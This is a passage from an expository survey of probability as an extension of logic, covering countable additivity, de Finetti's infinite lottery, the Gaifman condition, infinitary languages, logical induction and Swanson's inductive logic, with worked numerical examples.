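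One reason for the policy is that the consistency theorems behind Jaynes's theory cover only finite sets. The other is that arithmetic on infinite collections can prove almost anything, which Jaynes illustrates in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* with an old parlour game. For example, the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... sums to 1. Let s_n be the sum of its first n terms, with s_0 = 0. For any number, say 7, we can write the nth term as (s_n − 7) − (s_(n−1) − 7). When we write every term this way, each bracket except the one with s_0 appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If we cancel all these pairs, only −(0 − 7) remains, so the sum appears to equal 7. The mistake disappears if we stop after n terms, because the sum is then (s_n − 7) − (0 − 7) = s_n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

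The policy allows infinite sets but makes the limiting process part of the problem. The premises X_n and Y_n therefore count as two different problems, with probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3 for s1, even though they converge to the same infinite premise. Jaynes gave no general test for whether a limiting process is well-behaved.

### Van Horn's use of measure theory

Van Horn's example concerns two numbers, x and y, each at least 0 and less than 1. The premise is that y is less than x², and the query is that y is less than (1 − x)². We can make the problem finite by dividing the range of each number into n equal strips, with a symbol for each strip. The pairs of strips form a grid of n² cells, and exactly one cell contains the point (x, y). A cell counts as lying under a curve if its upper right corner is on or below the curve.

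| Strips (n) | Cells that satisfy the premise | Cells that also satisfy the query | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 4 | 0.118 |
| 30 | 303 | 63 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 3,343 | 793 | 0.237 |
| Limit | 1/3 of the square | 1/12 of the square | 0.25 |

The limits are areas. The area under the curve y = x² is 1/3. The two curves cross at x = 1/2, and the region below both has an area of 1/24 on each side of that line, or 1/12 in total. The probability is therefore (1/12)/(1/3) = 1/4.

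Measure theory removes the need to construct such a grid for every problem. Van Horn writes a truth assignment as an infinite sequence of binary digits, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The fair-coin measure treats these digits as independent tosses of a fair coin, so each string of n initial digits has probability 1/2^n. A formula that is true in k of the 2^n assignments to its symbols has measure k/2^n. The ratio of two finite formulas' measures therefore equals the counting ratio. In this sense, the fair-coin measure is the uniform distribution over infinite truth assignments.

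To represent x and y, we can let the odd-numbered symbols record the binary digits of x and the even-numbered ones those of y. The first 2k symbols then place the point in one of 4^k equal cells, and the fair-coin measure of a region is its area. (Some numbers have two binary expansions, such as 0.1000... and 0.0111... for one half. Van Horn leaves out the sequences that end in an endless run of 1s, which have a total measure of 0.)

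A set of assignments is measurable if we can build it from finite formulas by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Van Horn proves that finite formulas can approximate any measurable query and any measurable premise with positive measure so that their counting ratios converge to the ratio of the measures. For example, if the premise has measure 1/3 and each formula differs from its target on a set of measure at most 1/1,000, the counting ratio is off by less than 0.01. Jaynes's policy therefore works for this class of problems, and nobody has to construct the limiting process by hand.

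### Why countable additivity comes free for finite formulas

Every finitely additive probability on the finite formulas, not just the fair-coin measure, extends uniquely to a countably additive probability on the infinite sequences.

Countable additivity adds no new constraint on finite formulas. Suppose a finite formula A is true exactly when one of the mutually exclusive formulas A1, A2, A3 and so on is true. Let B_n be the formula "A is true, but none of A1 to A_n is". Each B_n implies the ones before it, and no assignment satisfies them all.

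Suppose each B_n were satisfiable. At least one value of s1 would then be compatible with every B_n, because if "true" conflicted with one of them and "false" with another, the stronger of the two would be unsatisfiable. We can fix that value, choose a value of s2 in the same way, and continue. The result is an assignment that satisfies every B_n, since each contains only finitely many symbols. But no such assignment exists, so some B_n must be a contradiction. A is therefore equivalent to "A1 or A2 or ... or A_n", and all the later formulas on the list are contradictions with probability 0, so finite additivity is enough to give the right sum.

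Mathematicians call this property compactness. If a probability is countably additive on the finite formulas, it extends uniquely to all measurable sets, by a standard theorem that Van Horn cites. For example, Carnap's c* for a single property, defined on the sentences without "all" and "some", has exactly one countably additive extension. This uniqueness holds only among *countably additive* extensions, and other extensions can be finitely but not countably additive.

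### The lottery that nobody wins

The infinite lottery can be treated as the limit of lotteries with N tickets. In a lottery with N tickets, the probability that none of the first n wins is 1 − n/N, which approaches 1 for every fixed n as N grows. With a million tickets, the winner is outside the first thousand with probability 0.999. In the limit, a finite formula has probability 1 if it is true when none of the tickets it mentions wins, and probability 0 otherwise.

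As the finite lotteries grow, the probability that any given ticket wins goes to 0, so the countably additive extension puts all the probability on the one assignment in which every symbol is false. No ticket wins in that assignment, although the premise was that exactly one does. Each finite lottery gives probability 1 to "some ticket wins", but in an infinite language no finite formula is equivalent to this statement, so convergence on finite formulas doesn't preserve its probability.

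Limits of finite problems can also give other answers. In a fair lottery with N tickets, we can approximate "some ticket wins" by "one of the first n tickets wins", which has probability n/N if n is at most N. If N goes to infinity before n does, the limit is 0. If they go to infinity together, the limit is 1 when n equals N and 1/2 when n is half of N. The premise that there is a winner supports 1. But each ticket's probability still tends to 0, so anyone who accepts 1 has used limits of finite problems to reach de Finetti's lottery, which is finitely but not countably additive.

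### Can experience test countable additivity?

Vladimir Vovk, in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, constructs a probability of this kind for an endless series of trials, in which 1 means that some event occurs and 0 that it doesn't. Let e_k be the sequence with a 1 in place k and 0 everywhere else. A free ultrafilter classifies every set of positive integers as large or small, and sets with only one member are small. A set of sequences has probability 1 if it contains e_k for a large set of values of k, and probability 0 otherwise. The event therefore has probability 0 on any given trial, because only one e_k has a 1 there. But it has probability 1 of occurring eventually, because every e_k has a 1 somewhere. A second version uses generalized limits of relative frequencies, which allows values between 0 and 1.

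If you wait for the first 1, these probabilities make you certain that it will come, but also certain, for every n, that it won't come in the first n trials. Vovk uses this to make sense of Kolmogorov's remark that an event of probability zero may happen in a long series of trials. Kolmogorov made the remark before introducing the axiom equivalent to countable additivity, whose empirical meaning he thought "almost impossible to elucidate".

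Vovk's probability and the countably additive one that makes 0 certain on every trial assign the same probability to every result of any fixed number of trials, so no such result can distinguish them. Even a 1 on trial 7 wouldn't support one over the other under Bayes' rule, since it has probability 0 under both.

Countable additivity still affects what people learn from experience. Suppose you think it equally likely that the event will never occur and that Vovk's probability is correct. Under both hypotheses, each of the first n trials is certain to be 0, so after a million zeros you will still give the event a probability of 1/2 of occurring eventually. With a countably additive probability that gives "never" a positive probability, the probability of "never" approaches 1 as the zeros continue, because the probability that the first 1 comes after trial n approaches 0 as n grows. For example,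 if "never" has probability 1/2 and the first 1 comes on trial k with probability 1/2^(k+1), ten zeros in a row raise the probability of "never" to 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999.

This is why the axiom matters in debates about whether science can discover the truth. According to *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Juhl and Kelly called it "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" and wanted philosophers to examine it closely. Huttegger argues that, because nobody observes infinitely many coin tosses, we should think of convergence in terms of an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. In the example, however, the two people still differ when we consider only finite numbers of observations. The second person can say how many zeros would make "never" 99.9% probable, but for the first person no number is enough.

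Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe showed that if a finitely additive probability agrees with a countably additive one on every countable union of finite formulas, the two agree on all measurable sets. Any such disagreement between a merely finitely additive probability and a countably additive one that match on finite formulas must therefore include at least one of these unions. An example of such a union is "a 1 occurs eventually", which a finite number of observations can verify, though no number fixed in advance is sure to be enough. Where the two differ on a union, the merely finitely additive probability must be higher, because the union follows from each of its finite formulas. It therefore makes it more probable that something will happen eventually, but no more probable that it will happen by any given date.

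### Unbounded quantities

Binary digits can encode a number between 0 and 1, but Van Horn acknowledges that this encoding and the fair-coin measure aren't enough for a quantity that can take any real value. If the quantity is uniformly distributed between −L and L, the probability that it lies between −1,000 and 1,000 is 1,000/L once L exceeds 1,000. As in the lottery, this probability approaches 0 as L grows, and so does that of any other bounded interval, even though the total probability stays 1.

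With a measurement, the limit can give a sensible answer. Suppose an instrument reads 10, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. As L grows, the probability that the true value is between 9 and 11 approaches 0.683. One could reach this answer through finite problems by dividing the range into ever finer cells.

But it isn't enough for the probabilities to converge separately for each possible observation. In Dubins's example with N tickets, the probability of A approaches 0 for any given number on the screen. With a million tickets, however, the number still has a nearly 1/2 chance of being above 29, and any such number makes A more than 99.9% probable. The statistician Mervyn Stone therefore proposed a stricter limit, in which the finite answers must be close to the limiting answer except for observations whose total probability in the finite problem approaches 0. Dubins's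 example fails this test, but the measurement passes because only readings near −L or L give a noticeably different answer, and their probability shrinks as L grows. Stone's condition gives "well-behaved" a reasonable meaning, but a problem that fails it still has no answer.

In cosmology there may be no measurement to help. *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers 2023) connects the difficulty of assigning probabilities to pocket universes with the older paradox of a uniform probability over an infinite set.

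### Which distribution is uniform?

Even for a bounded quantity, "uniform" depends on what the symbols encode. Let y be the area of a square and z the length of its side, so that y = z². Van Horn's premise that y is less than x² then becomes "z is less than x", and the query becomes "z is less than 1 − x". If the symbols encode the digits of x and z instead of x and y, the fair-coin measure makes z uniform instead of y. The region where z is less than x has an area of 1/2, and the part where z is also less than 1 − x has an area of 1/4. The probability of the query given the premise is therefore 1/2 instead of the earlier 1/4, although the premise and the query are equivalent to the original ones.

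We could try to avoid the choice by including the digits of both y and z. With two binary digits for each, both quantities fall into one of four intervals, and the equation y = z² allows only six of the sixteen combinations:

| Interval of z | Possible intervals of y | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2, 1/2 to 3/4 | 2 |
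| 3/4 to 1 | 1/2 to 3/4, 3/4 to 1 | 2 |

Two of the six combinations have z below 1/2, so the counting rule gives that statement a probability of 1/3. As the number of digits increases, the probability approaches 3/8, which is halfway between the 1/2 that comes from spreading z evenly and the 1/4 that comes from spreading y evenly. If we record z much more finely than y, it moves towards 1/2, and if we do the reverse, it moves towards 1/4. The answer now depends on how finely we record each variable relative to the other, which is little better than depending on which one we spread evenly.

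Van Horn expresses any continuous distribution by adding a uniformly distributed number p to the language and defining the quantity of interest as a suitable function of p. Setting the side z equal to p spreads the side evenly, while setting it equal to √p spreads the area evenly. The theory can therefore represent either answer, but only after someone has decided which quantity is evenly spread. That decision belongs in the premise if it reflects real information; otherwise, the probability isn't purely logical.

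### Can a program find the limit?

Van Horn's theorem guarantees that approximating formulas exist but gives no general method for finding them. Van Horn wants to extend the language to more measurable sets while keeping the probabilities computable, as seems appropriate for a logic, and believes this is possible. In the discussion below *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn suggested that a logical system might need only those countable unions that are computable.

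That restriction alone isn't enough. Suppose a program runs another computation step by step, printing a contradiction after each step until the computation finishes, and then printing "s1". Let the query be that at least one of the printed formulas is true. The fair-coin measure gives this query probability 1/2 if the computation ever finishes and 0 if it doesn't. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every computation whether it finishes, so no program can find the probability of every query of this form, even though a program can list the formulas in each query. Lopez-Wild's theorem that computable probabilities must be countably additive doesn't help, because it doesn't imply that countably additive probabilities are computable.

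### Does anyone need infinite statements?

These gaps wouldn't matter much if people could do without infinite statements. David Chapman, a writer with a background in artificial intelligence, argues in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on the website Meaningness, that Jaynes's programme extends only propositional logic, the weakest kind. He argues that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, which can also express relations between objects, as in "every vertebrate has exactly one father".

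Chapman's main example is a genetic test on an animal called Edward. After the test, it is 99% probable that Arthur is Edward's father, 99% probable that Harold is, and only 1% probable that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Chapman asks how this should affect the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father, and says the question is outside the scope of probability theory.

But finite additivity gives a clear answer. Each finding is false with probability 1%, so all three are true with probability at least 97%. Together they contradict the law, so the law's probability is at most 3%. *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply to Chapman, makes a similar complaint about his essay as a whole and regards the essay's criticisms as mostly about notation and the ambiguity of English.

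Chapman's argument is stronger for evidence in favour of a law. The three percentages don't show how probable the law was before the test, or how much finding a thousand animals with one father each should raise that probability. Answering those questions requires a prior probability for a universal statement. Chapman concludes that a general theory combining probabilities and quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") is out of reach. That is too pessimistic about assigning probabilities to quantified sentences, since *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) constructs such probabilities for a higher-order logic.

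In *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, Van Horn (2017) agrees that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic. On this view, predicate logic is for building mathematical models, and probability theory is for reasoning about which possibilities are true. Van Horn's later essay, *Why Not Extend Predicate Logic?*, adds that finite queries are enough because people make only finitely many observations.

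That essay also points out that infinity is often just a convenience. The total of many small, independent disturbances has a complicated exact distribution, but it approaches a normal curve as the number of disturbances grows. For coin tosses, the probability that the number of heads is at most one standard deviation above average is 0.864 for 100 tosses, 0.844 for 10,000 and 0.842 for a million, while the normal curve gives 0.841. Someone who uses the curve is reasoning about a large finite number of tosses, and the finite-sets policy describes this practice well.

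The argument from finite observations is weaker when people ask whether a law is true. In *Plausible reasoning*, the opening chapter of his book, Jaynes explicitly allows propositions that nobody could ever check. One example is that Beethoven and Berlioz never met, which he believed but didn't expect anyone to establish. If that proposition is allowed even though nobody can check it, then "all ravens are black" should be allowed even though nobody can observe every raven.

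Van Horn concedes that the premise may have to be infinite. Such premises are often laws, and the convergence theorem usually doesn't cover them. For the law that all ravens are black, let s_i mean that individual i is a raven and t_i that it is black. "If s_i then t_i" is true in three of the four assignments to its two symbols. So the first n instances of the law together have measure (3/4)^n, which is less than one in a trillion for 100 individuals, and the whole law has measure 0.

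There is still a natural limit. If we approximate the law by any finite set of its instances that includes the one about the first individual, the probability that this individual is black is 2/3. But we can also approximate the law by requiring the first n instances if the first individual is black and the first n + 1 if it isn't. The probability is then 8/11 for every n, though the limiting premise is the same. The first series looks more natural, but each consists entirely of finite premises and has a stable limit, so the finite-sets policy permits either one until someone explains why only the first is well-behaved.

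## Can probabilities be given to quantified and infinitely long sentences?

Sentences with "all" and "some" can have probabilities, and if every individual has a name, the probabilities of sentences without quantifiers determine them. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, showed this by adding one condition to the rules of finite probability, which relates the probability of a universal sentence to the probabilities of its instances. The theorem does not determine the probabilities of the quantifier-free sentences. Later work has extended it to infinitely long sentences and looked for better ways to assign those initial probabilities.

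### The Gaifman condition

A first-order language has names a1, a2, a3 and so on, and predicates such as "is F" or "likes". A sentence without "all" or "some", such as "a1 is F or a2 likes a3", is called quantifier-free. It contains finitely many simple statements, and we can treat each one as a propositional symbol.

The Gaifman condition is

P(everything is F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(a1 is F and a2 is F and ... and an is F).

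The same must hold when any other formula replaces "is F", including one with its own quantifiers. So the probability of "something is F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "a1 is F or a2 is F or ... or an is F".

By Gaifman's theorem, any finitely additive probability on the quantifier-free sentences extends in exactly one way to all first-order sentences if the extension must satisfy this condition. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) proves uniqueness by working outwards from the innermost quantifier.

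Suppose the individuals are people, and a separate fair coin toss decides for each person x and each person y whether x likes y. How probable is it that everyone likes someone? The first n people all like at least one of the first m with probability

(1 − 1/2^m)^n.

For any fixed n, this probability approaches 1 as m grows, so the first n people all like someone with probability 1. Since this holds for every n, "everyone likes someone" has probability 1. "There is someone whom everyone likes" has probability 0. The first n people all like a given person with probability 1/2^n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the probability that everyone likes that person is 0. Adding up finitely many of these zeros still gives 0.

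The Gaifman condition also determines the order of the limits. Here m goes to infinity first, because "someone" comes inside the scope of "everyone". If m and n instead grew together, with n equal to 2^m, the expression above would approach 1/e, or about 0.37. Fixing the order removes one of the ambiguities that affect limits of finite problems.

### A winner without a name

De Finetti's infinite lottery violates the condition. Every ticket has a name, and "some ticket wins" has probability 1. But "a1 wins or a2 wins or ... or an wins" has probability 0 for every n, so the limit of these probabilities as n grows is also 0.

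The lottery still satisfies all the finite rules, and in a sense it is even countably additive. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, by Marcus Hutter and three colleagues, proves that every finitely additive probability on sentences is countably additive on the sets of structures those sentences describe. A structure is a set of individuals with an interpretation of every name and predicate. No set of first-order sentences can express that a1, a2, a3, ... are all the tickets, so some structures contain extra tickets without names. In de Finetti's lottery, all the probability goes to structures in which an unnamed ticket wins.

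In a first-order language, the argument over countable additivity is about which structures are possible. If the named tickets are the only ones, structures in which the winning ticket has no name must get probability 0, as they do under the Gaifman condition. If we keep only the lottery's quantifier-free probabilities and extend them by Gaifman's theorem, the sentence "no ticket wins" gets probability 1.

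The conflict appears even earlier if the language has a term for "the number drawn". Gaifman and Snir show that an extension then exists only if the probability that the number drawn is among the first n approaches 1 as n grows. In de Finetti's lottery this probability is 0 for every n, so no extension exists.

The condition is reasonable only when everything in the domain has a name. Suppose a language has a single name, a. The condition then makes "everything is F" as probable as "a is F", so it gives "a is F, but something else isn't" a probability of 0. That sentence is consistent, so logic provides no reason to rule it out. The condition therefore expresses an assumption about the domain, which belongs in the premise.

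In an uncountable domain, the condition has the same fault that Howson's rule would have. If every point of an interval has a name and one point is chosen uniformly at random, the condition makes it certain that no point is chosen. Gaifman and Snir note that countable additivity no longer guarantees the condition in such domains. Gaifman's theorem therefore supports countable additivity only for domains whose members can all be named in a numbered list.

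### Sentences of infinite length

In a richer language, we can state that the named tickets are the only ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitary Logic* defines a family of languages L(κ,λ), in which "and" and "or" can join any set of fewer than κ formulas, and a quantifier can cover any sequence of fewer than λ variables. The most useful one for probability is L(ω1,ω), in which "and" and "or" can join countably many formulas, but a quantifier can cover only finitely many variables. "Every ticket is a1 or a2 or a3 or ..." is a single sentence in this language.

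Dana Scott and Peter Krauss showed in 1966 that Gaifman's framework also works for L(ω1,ω). The probability of an infinite disjunction or conjunction has to be the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. Compactness made this continuity automatic for finite sentences, but compactness fails for L(ω1,ω). For example, "Some ticket among a1, a2, a3, ... wins" is consistent with any finite number of the sentences "a1 loses", "a2 loses" and so on, but not with all of them. Continuity therefore has to be required separately, and de Finetti's lottery violates it.

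Howson writes the lottery as a sentence of this language. It states that there is only one draw and that the draw has exactly one of the properties "is number 1", "is number 2" and so on. A proof in this logic may have infinitely many steps, because one rule lets us infer "A1 and A2 and A3 and ..." once we have proved every part. With this rule, any conclusion that follows from a countable set of premises has a proof. Scott thought that L(ω1,ω) was related to first-order logic as Kolmogorov's countable unions are to finite ones. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, proposes going beyond formal languages to match the full power of mathematical probability.

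An example shows how much this settles. Let A be the statement that the share of Fs among a1, a2, a3 and so on approaches one half. Written out, it is an infinite conjunction of infinite disjunctions of infinite conjunctions:

for every k, there is an N such that, for every n from N onwards, the share of Fs among the first n individuals is within 1/k of one half.

Each clause about a particular k and n is quantifier-free, so the finite probabilities determine the probability of A. Carnap's c†, which treats each individual like the toss of a fair coin, gives A probability 1. His c* gives it probability 0, because it spreads probability evenly over the possible long-run shares from 0 to 1, so no single share has positive probability. Both functions obey every rule of Scott and Krauss's logic, which determines how to extend probabilities from finite sentences to infinite ones but not whether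 to start with c† or c*.

### Learning the truth about every sentence

Gaifman and Snir consider a language that contains arithmetic, with a name for every natural number and symbols for addition and multiplication, and finitely many empirical predicates. For example, "H(n)" might mean that toss n of a coin lands heads. All the structures they allow share the same numbers and arithmetic and differ only in the empirical facts. This language can express complicated hypotheses, for instance that the coin lands heads exactly on the prime-numbered tosses, or that the sequence of tosses is random in some specified sense.

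Suppose someone carries out a series of tests that together distinguish any two of these structures, such as observing every toss in turn. Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1, the conditional probability of each sentence in the language, given the results so far, approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. This holds for sentences with any number of quantifiers, such as "heads occurs infinitely often", which no finite series of tosses can verify or refute. It also holds when the choice of each test depends on earlier results.

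They prove a second result about people with different priors. Call two priors compatible if they give probability 0 to exactly the same sets of structures. If two people have compatible priors and see the same evidence, then with probability 1 the largest difference between their probabilities, across all sentences, approaches 0 as the evidence grows. The two people come to agree even about questions that the evidence never settles in advance, such as how the next toss will land. For example, after three Fs in three observations, two members of Carnap's λ-continuum, c* and the function with λ = 0.1, give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.98 that the next observation will be F. After 600 Fs in 1,000 observations, both give about 0.60. c†, which is incompatible with both, stays at 0.50.

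"With probability 1" means with probability 1 under the person's initial prior. Under c†, the law "everything is F" keeps its probability of 0 even if it is true. The theorem allows this because c† gives probability 0 to a world in which everything is F. Gaifman and Snir therefore call their result an "inner justification". It doesn't justify the prior itself or give a general estimate of how long convergence will take.

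### The price of an open mind

For the theorem to be reassuring, the prior should give positive probability to as many consistent sentences as possible. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it does not.

They show that some dogmatism is unavoidable for any prior definable in arithmetic. A prior is definable if a formula of arithmetic specifies its values on quantifier-free sentences to any desired precision. Every computable prior is definable, and so are many uncomputable ones. Now number the sentences of arithmetic, and let T state that H(n) holds exactly when sentence n is true. T is consistent, and only one arrangement of heads and tails satisfies it. Suppose a definable prior gave T a positive probability. Sentence n would then be true if and only if "T and H(n)" had positive probability. This would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski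 proved impossible. Every definable prior therefore gives T probability 0.

A computable prior also misses much simpler hypotheses. The argument develops an idea of Putnam's. At each step we ask the prior for the probability that the next individual is F, and let the individual be F only if this probability is at most one half. For c*, this gives the following pattern:

| Individual | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
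|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of F under c*, given the earlier ones | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Actual result | F | not F | F | not F | F | not F |

The pattern simply alternates, and a child would notice it after a dozen cases. But c* never gives the actual result a probability above one half, so the hypothesis that the pattern continues for ever has a prior of 0. We could mix c* with a prior that favours alternation, but the mixture would also be computable, and the same procedure would produce another pattern that it couldn't learn. (For other computable priors the procedure may have to use a margin slightly above one half, because a program can't always tell whether a number it is approximating is exactly one half.)

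More complicated priors can be less dogmatic. When the empirical symbols are all predicates, Gaifman and Snir construct a prior that gives positive probability to every consistent law of the form "for all x, x meets condition C", where a finite calculation can check C for any given x. No program can compute this prior, but one can produce successive estimates that converge on each of its values, with no way to tell when an estimate is close enough. In general, for each level of definability, some prior one level higher gives positive probability to every sentence that any prior on the lower level does. Gaifman and Snir leave open whether this pattern also holds on a finer scale, among priors that are all computable.

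### A prior that can confirm every law

Hutter and colleagues use higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. They want probabilities that agree with what a reasoner already knows and reduce to ordinary deduction when every probability is 0 or 1. The probabilities should also let the reasoner learn from evidence and confirm universal laws.

They meet the last of these demands by combining the Gaifman condition with a second condition, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, which requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in at least one "separating" structure. In such a structure, if two properties or functions that the language can describe differ, they differ for something with a name. The restriction to separating structures is necessary because the Gaifman condition can conflict with giving every consistent sentence positive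 probability, as it did with "a is F, but something else isn't" when a was the only name.

The two conditions are together equivalent to being able to confirm every universal law that is true in some separating structure. The calculation for a single law is short:

P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator (the probability of the observed instances) approaches P(law), which is positive, so the ratio approaches 1. For example, a law with prior probability 0.01 reaches 0.5 once the denominator has fallen to 0.02. Without the Gaifman condition, the denominator might never fall below 0.02. The law would then never become more than 50% probable, because no observation could rule out an exception that has no name.

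To construct a prior of this kind, Hutter and colleagues list every sentence that is true in at least one separating structure, choose one such structure for each sentence, and give the structure chosen for sentence i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true, so sentence i has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

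This proves that suitable priors exist, but also that they can be very arbitrary. A law listed first has a prior probability of at least 1/2, while the same law listed thousandth is guaranteed only about one in a million and may have no more. Logic does not determine the order of the list or the choice of structures. The priors also can't treat all individuals alike, because laws with one named exception need positive probabilities too.

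No program can carry out the construction, because no program can decide for every sentence whether it is true in a separating structure. Hutter and colleagues describe how an artificial agent could use such a prior, but call the agent fictitious and leave finding good approximations to future work.

Their guarantee also depends on which descriptions the language allows. Suppose it allows "the number that isn't black". In a structure where the only exception to "all are black" lies beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, this description names the exception. The structure may then count as separating, and the prior may have to give this case a positive probability. Observing that 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers are black can't rule it out, so "all are black" may remain in doubt for ever. Hutter and colleagues avoid this by leaving such descriptions out of their logic.

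### Computable beliefs that become coherent

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues instead aimed to describe a reasoner with limited time, who may be unsure about mathematics. Gaifman and Snir's priors give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 from the start, but a person who hasn't calculated some distant digit of π might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 1/10.

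A logical inductor is a program that publishes probabilities for more and more sentences each day, while a separate program keeps proving theorems from some chosen axioms. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if tickets on a sentence and its negation each cost 45 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure to own a dollar's worth of tickets. If the gap never closed, the trader could keep doing this forever, so the prices must eventually add up to a dollar.

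Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that meets this requirement, although it is far too slow to be practical. They prove that each price converges and that the limits form a coherent probability, in which every theorem has probability 1. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. On any given day the prices can still be incoherent, and no program can compute in general how close they are to their limits.

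The limits violate the Gaifman condition. Take the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let C be the statement that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from them. A program can check that any particular number encodes no such proof, so every instance of C is a theorem and has probability 1 in the limit. The Gaifman condition would then require C to have probability 1 too. But Kurt Gödel proved that the axioms, if consistent, don't imply C, so its limiting probability is below 1.

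The missing probability belongs to structures in which something other than the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on encodes a proof of a contradiction. As in de Finetti's lottery, the exception has no name. A logical inductor gives these structures some probability. Gaifman and Snir exclude them, and accept that no program, and not even a formula of arithmetic, can then define the probabilities of all sentences. For someone who means the ordinary numbers, the Gaifman condition gives the right answer about C, but a program can approach only the logical inductor's probabilities.

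There are also many logical inductors. They agree in the limit about every sentence the axioms prove or disprove, but two of them can have different limits for C, depending on how their programs work. Avoiding exploitation restricts the probabilities of undecided sentences but doesn't determine them.

### An inductive logic with its own rules of proof

Swanson treats probability as a logic in its own right, with rules of proof on one side and an account of meaning on the other. The language allows countable conjunctions, so it can express the infinite lottery. A typical statement in it has the form "given X, A has probability p", and nine rules govern how to derive such statements from one another. They include rules for addition and multiplication. The continuity rule covers infinite combinations by requiring, for example, that

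P(A1 or A2 or A3 or ... | X) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A1 or A2 or ... or An | X).

Swanson interprets the statements in an "inductive model", which is a probability measure on a set of structures. In ordinary first-order logic, a conclusion has a proof from premises exactly when it is true in every structure where the premises are true. Swanson proves the counterpart of this completeness theorem for probabilities. One can derive a probability from assumptions exactly when it holds in every inductive model that satisfies them.

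This theorem also shows that the nine rules determine little without further assumptions. For the premise "p or q", one model gives p a probability of 2/3 and another gives it 0.9. Since both models satisfy the premise, we can't derive either figure from the rules. We can use the rules to work out the consequences of probabilities we already have, as we use deduction to work out the consequences of premises. To obtain new probabilities, Swanson adds a principle of indifference.

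### Indifference between symbols

Laplace's notion of equally possible cases depended on a judgement that nothing favours one case over another. Swanson replaces this judgement with an exact condition on language. If exchanging certain symbols turns the premise into an equivalent one, the same exchange must leave every probability unchanged. For instance, if the premise is that exactly one of s1 to s6 is true, exchanging any two of these symbols gives an equivalent premise, so each has probability 1/6.

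The condition is weaker than the counting rule. With the premise "p or q", we can exchange p and q, so they are equally probable. They can't both be below 1/2, because the probability of "p or q" would then be less than 1. But any common value from 1/2 to 1 is possible, while the counting rule gives exactly 2/3. With a single symbol s and no premise, the condition doesn't give s a probability of 1/2, because "not s" isn't a symbol and can't be exchanged with s. Van Horn reaches definite values in these cases because his requirements also let us replace the original symbols with new, interchangeable ones.

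The condition is too strong for the infinite lottery. Let the premise X be that exactly one of s1, s2, s3 and so on is true. Exchanging any two symbols turns X into an equivalent sentence, so every ticket must have the same probability of winning. The continuity rule makes that impossible, just as countable additivity does.

Therefore, no inductive model can satisfy the premise, treat the tickets as interchangeable and give them probabilities. The rules alone don't cause this conflict, since many models with unequal probabilities satisfy X. The argument also requires less than Norton's relabelling argument, because we exchange only two tickets at a time. Someone who uses this logic has to leave the tickets without probabilities, add information that distinguishes them, or give up either indifference or continuity. The examples listed in Swanson's table of contents include coin flips, coloured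 balls, a point on a rod and Bertrand's paradox about chords of a circle, but not an infinite lottery.

The same reasoning applies when the number of winners is unknown. Suppose there are infinitely many interchangeable symbols and no premise about how many are true. For any positive whole number k, there are countably many ways to choose which k symbols are true, and exchanging symbols shows that these ways are all equally probable. Each must then have probability 0, and by continuity so must "exactly k symbols are true". Summing over all k shows that, with probability 1, either no symbol is true or infinitely many are. Indifference and continuity together therefore exclude the fair lottery even when it is not assumed as a premise.

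Where indifference and continuity are compatible, they can still leave a great deal open. Suppose two balls are each either red or blue, and we can exchange the names of the balls and also the names of the colours. Each ball is then red with probability 1/2, but the probabilities for the pair can vary:

| Probability function | Both red | Both blue | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's c† | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
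| Carnap's c* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both balls certain to match | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three functions pass the test of indifference, and so does any mixture of them. We can extend each one to infinitely many balls without violating continuity or the Gaifman condition. "All the balls are red" then has probability 0 under c† and c*, but 1/2 under the third function, which makes all the balls certain to have the same colour. Mixtures give every value between 0 and 1/2, so with both kinds of symmetry we still have to decide how probable this law is before looking at any balls.

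## Can first-order probabilities be found by letting a finite domain grow?

If a premise uses only one-place predicates, such as "is F", the ratio we get by counting structures with N individuals usually converges as N grows. If the premise uses relations, such as "x likes y", the ratio may be undefined for every N or may never converge, and no program can decide in general whether it will converge.

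### The random-worlds method

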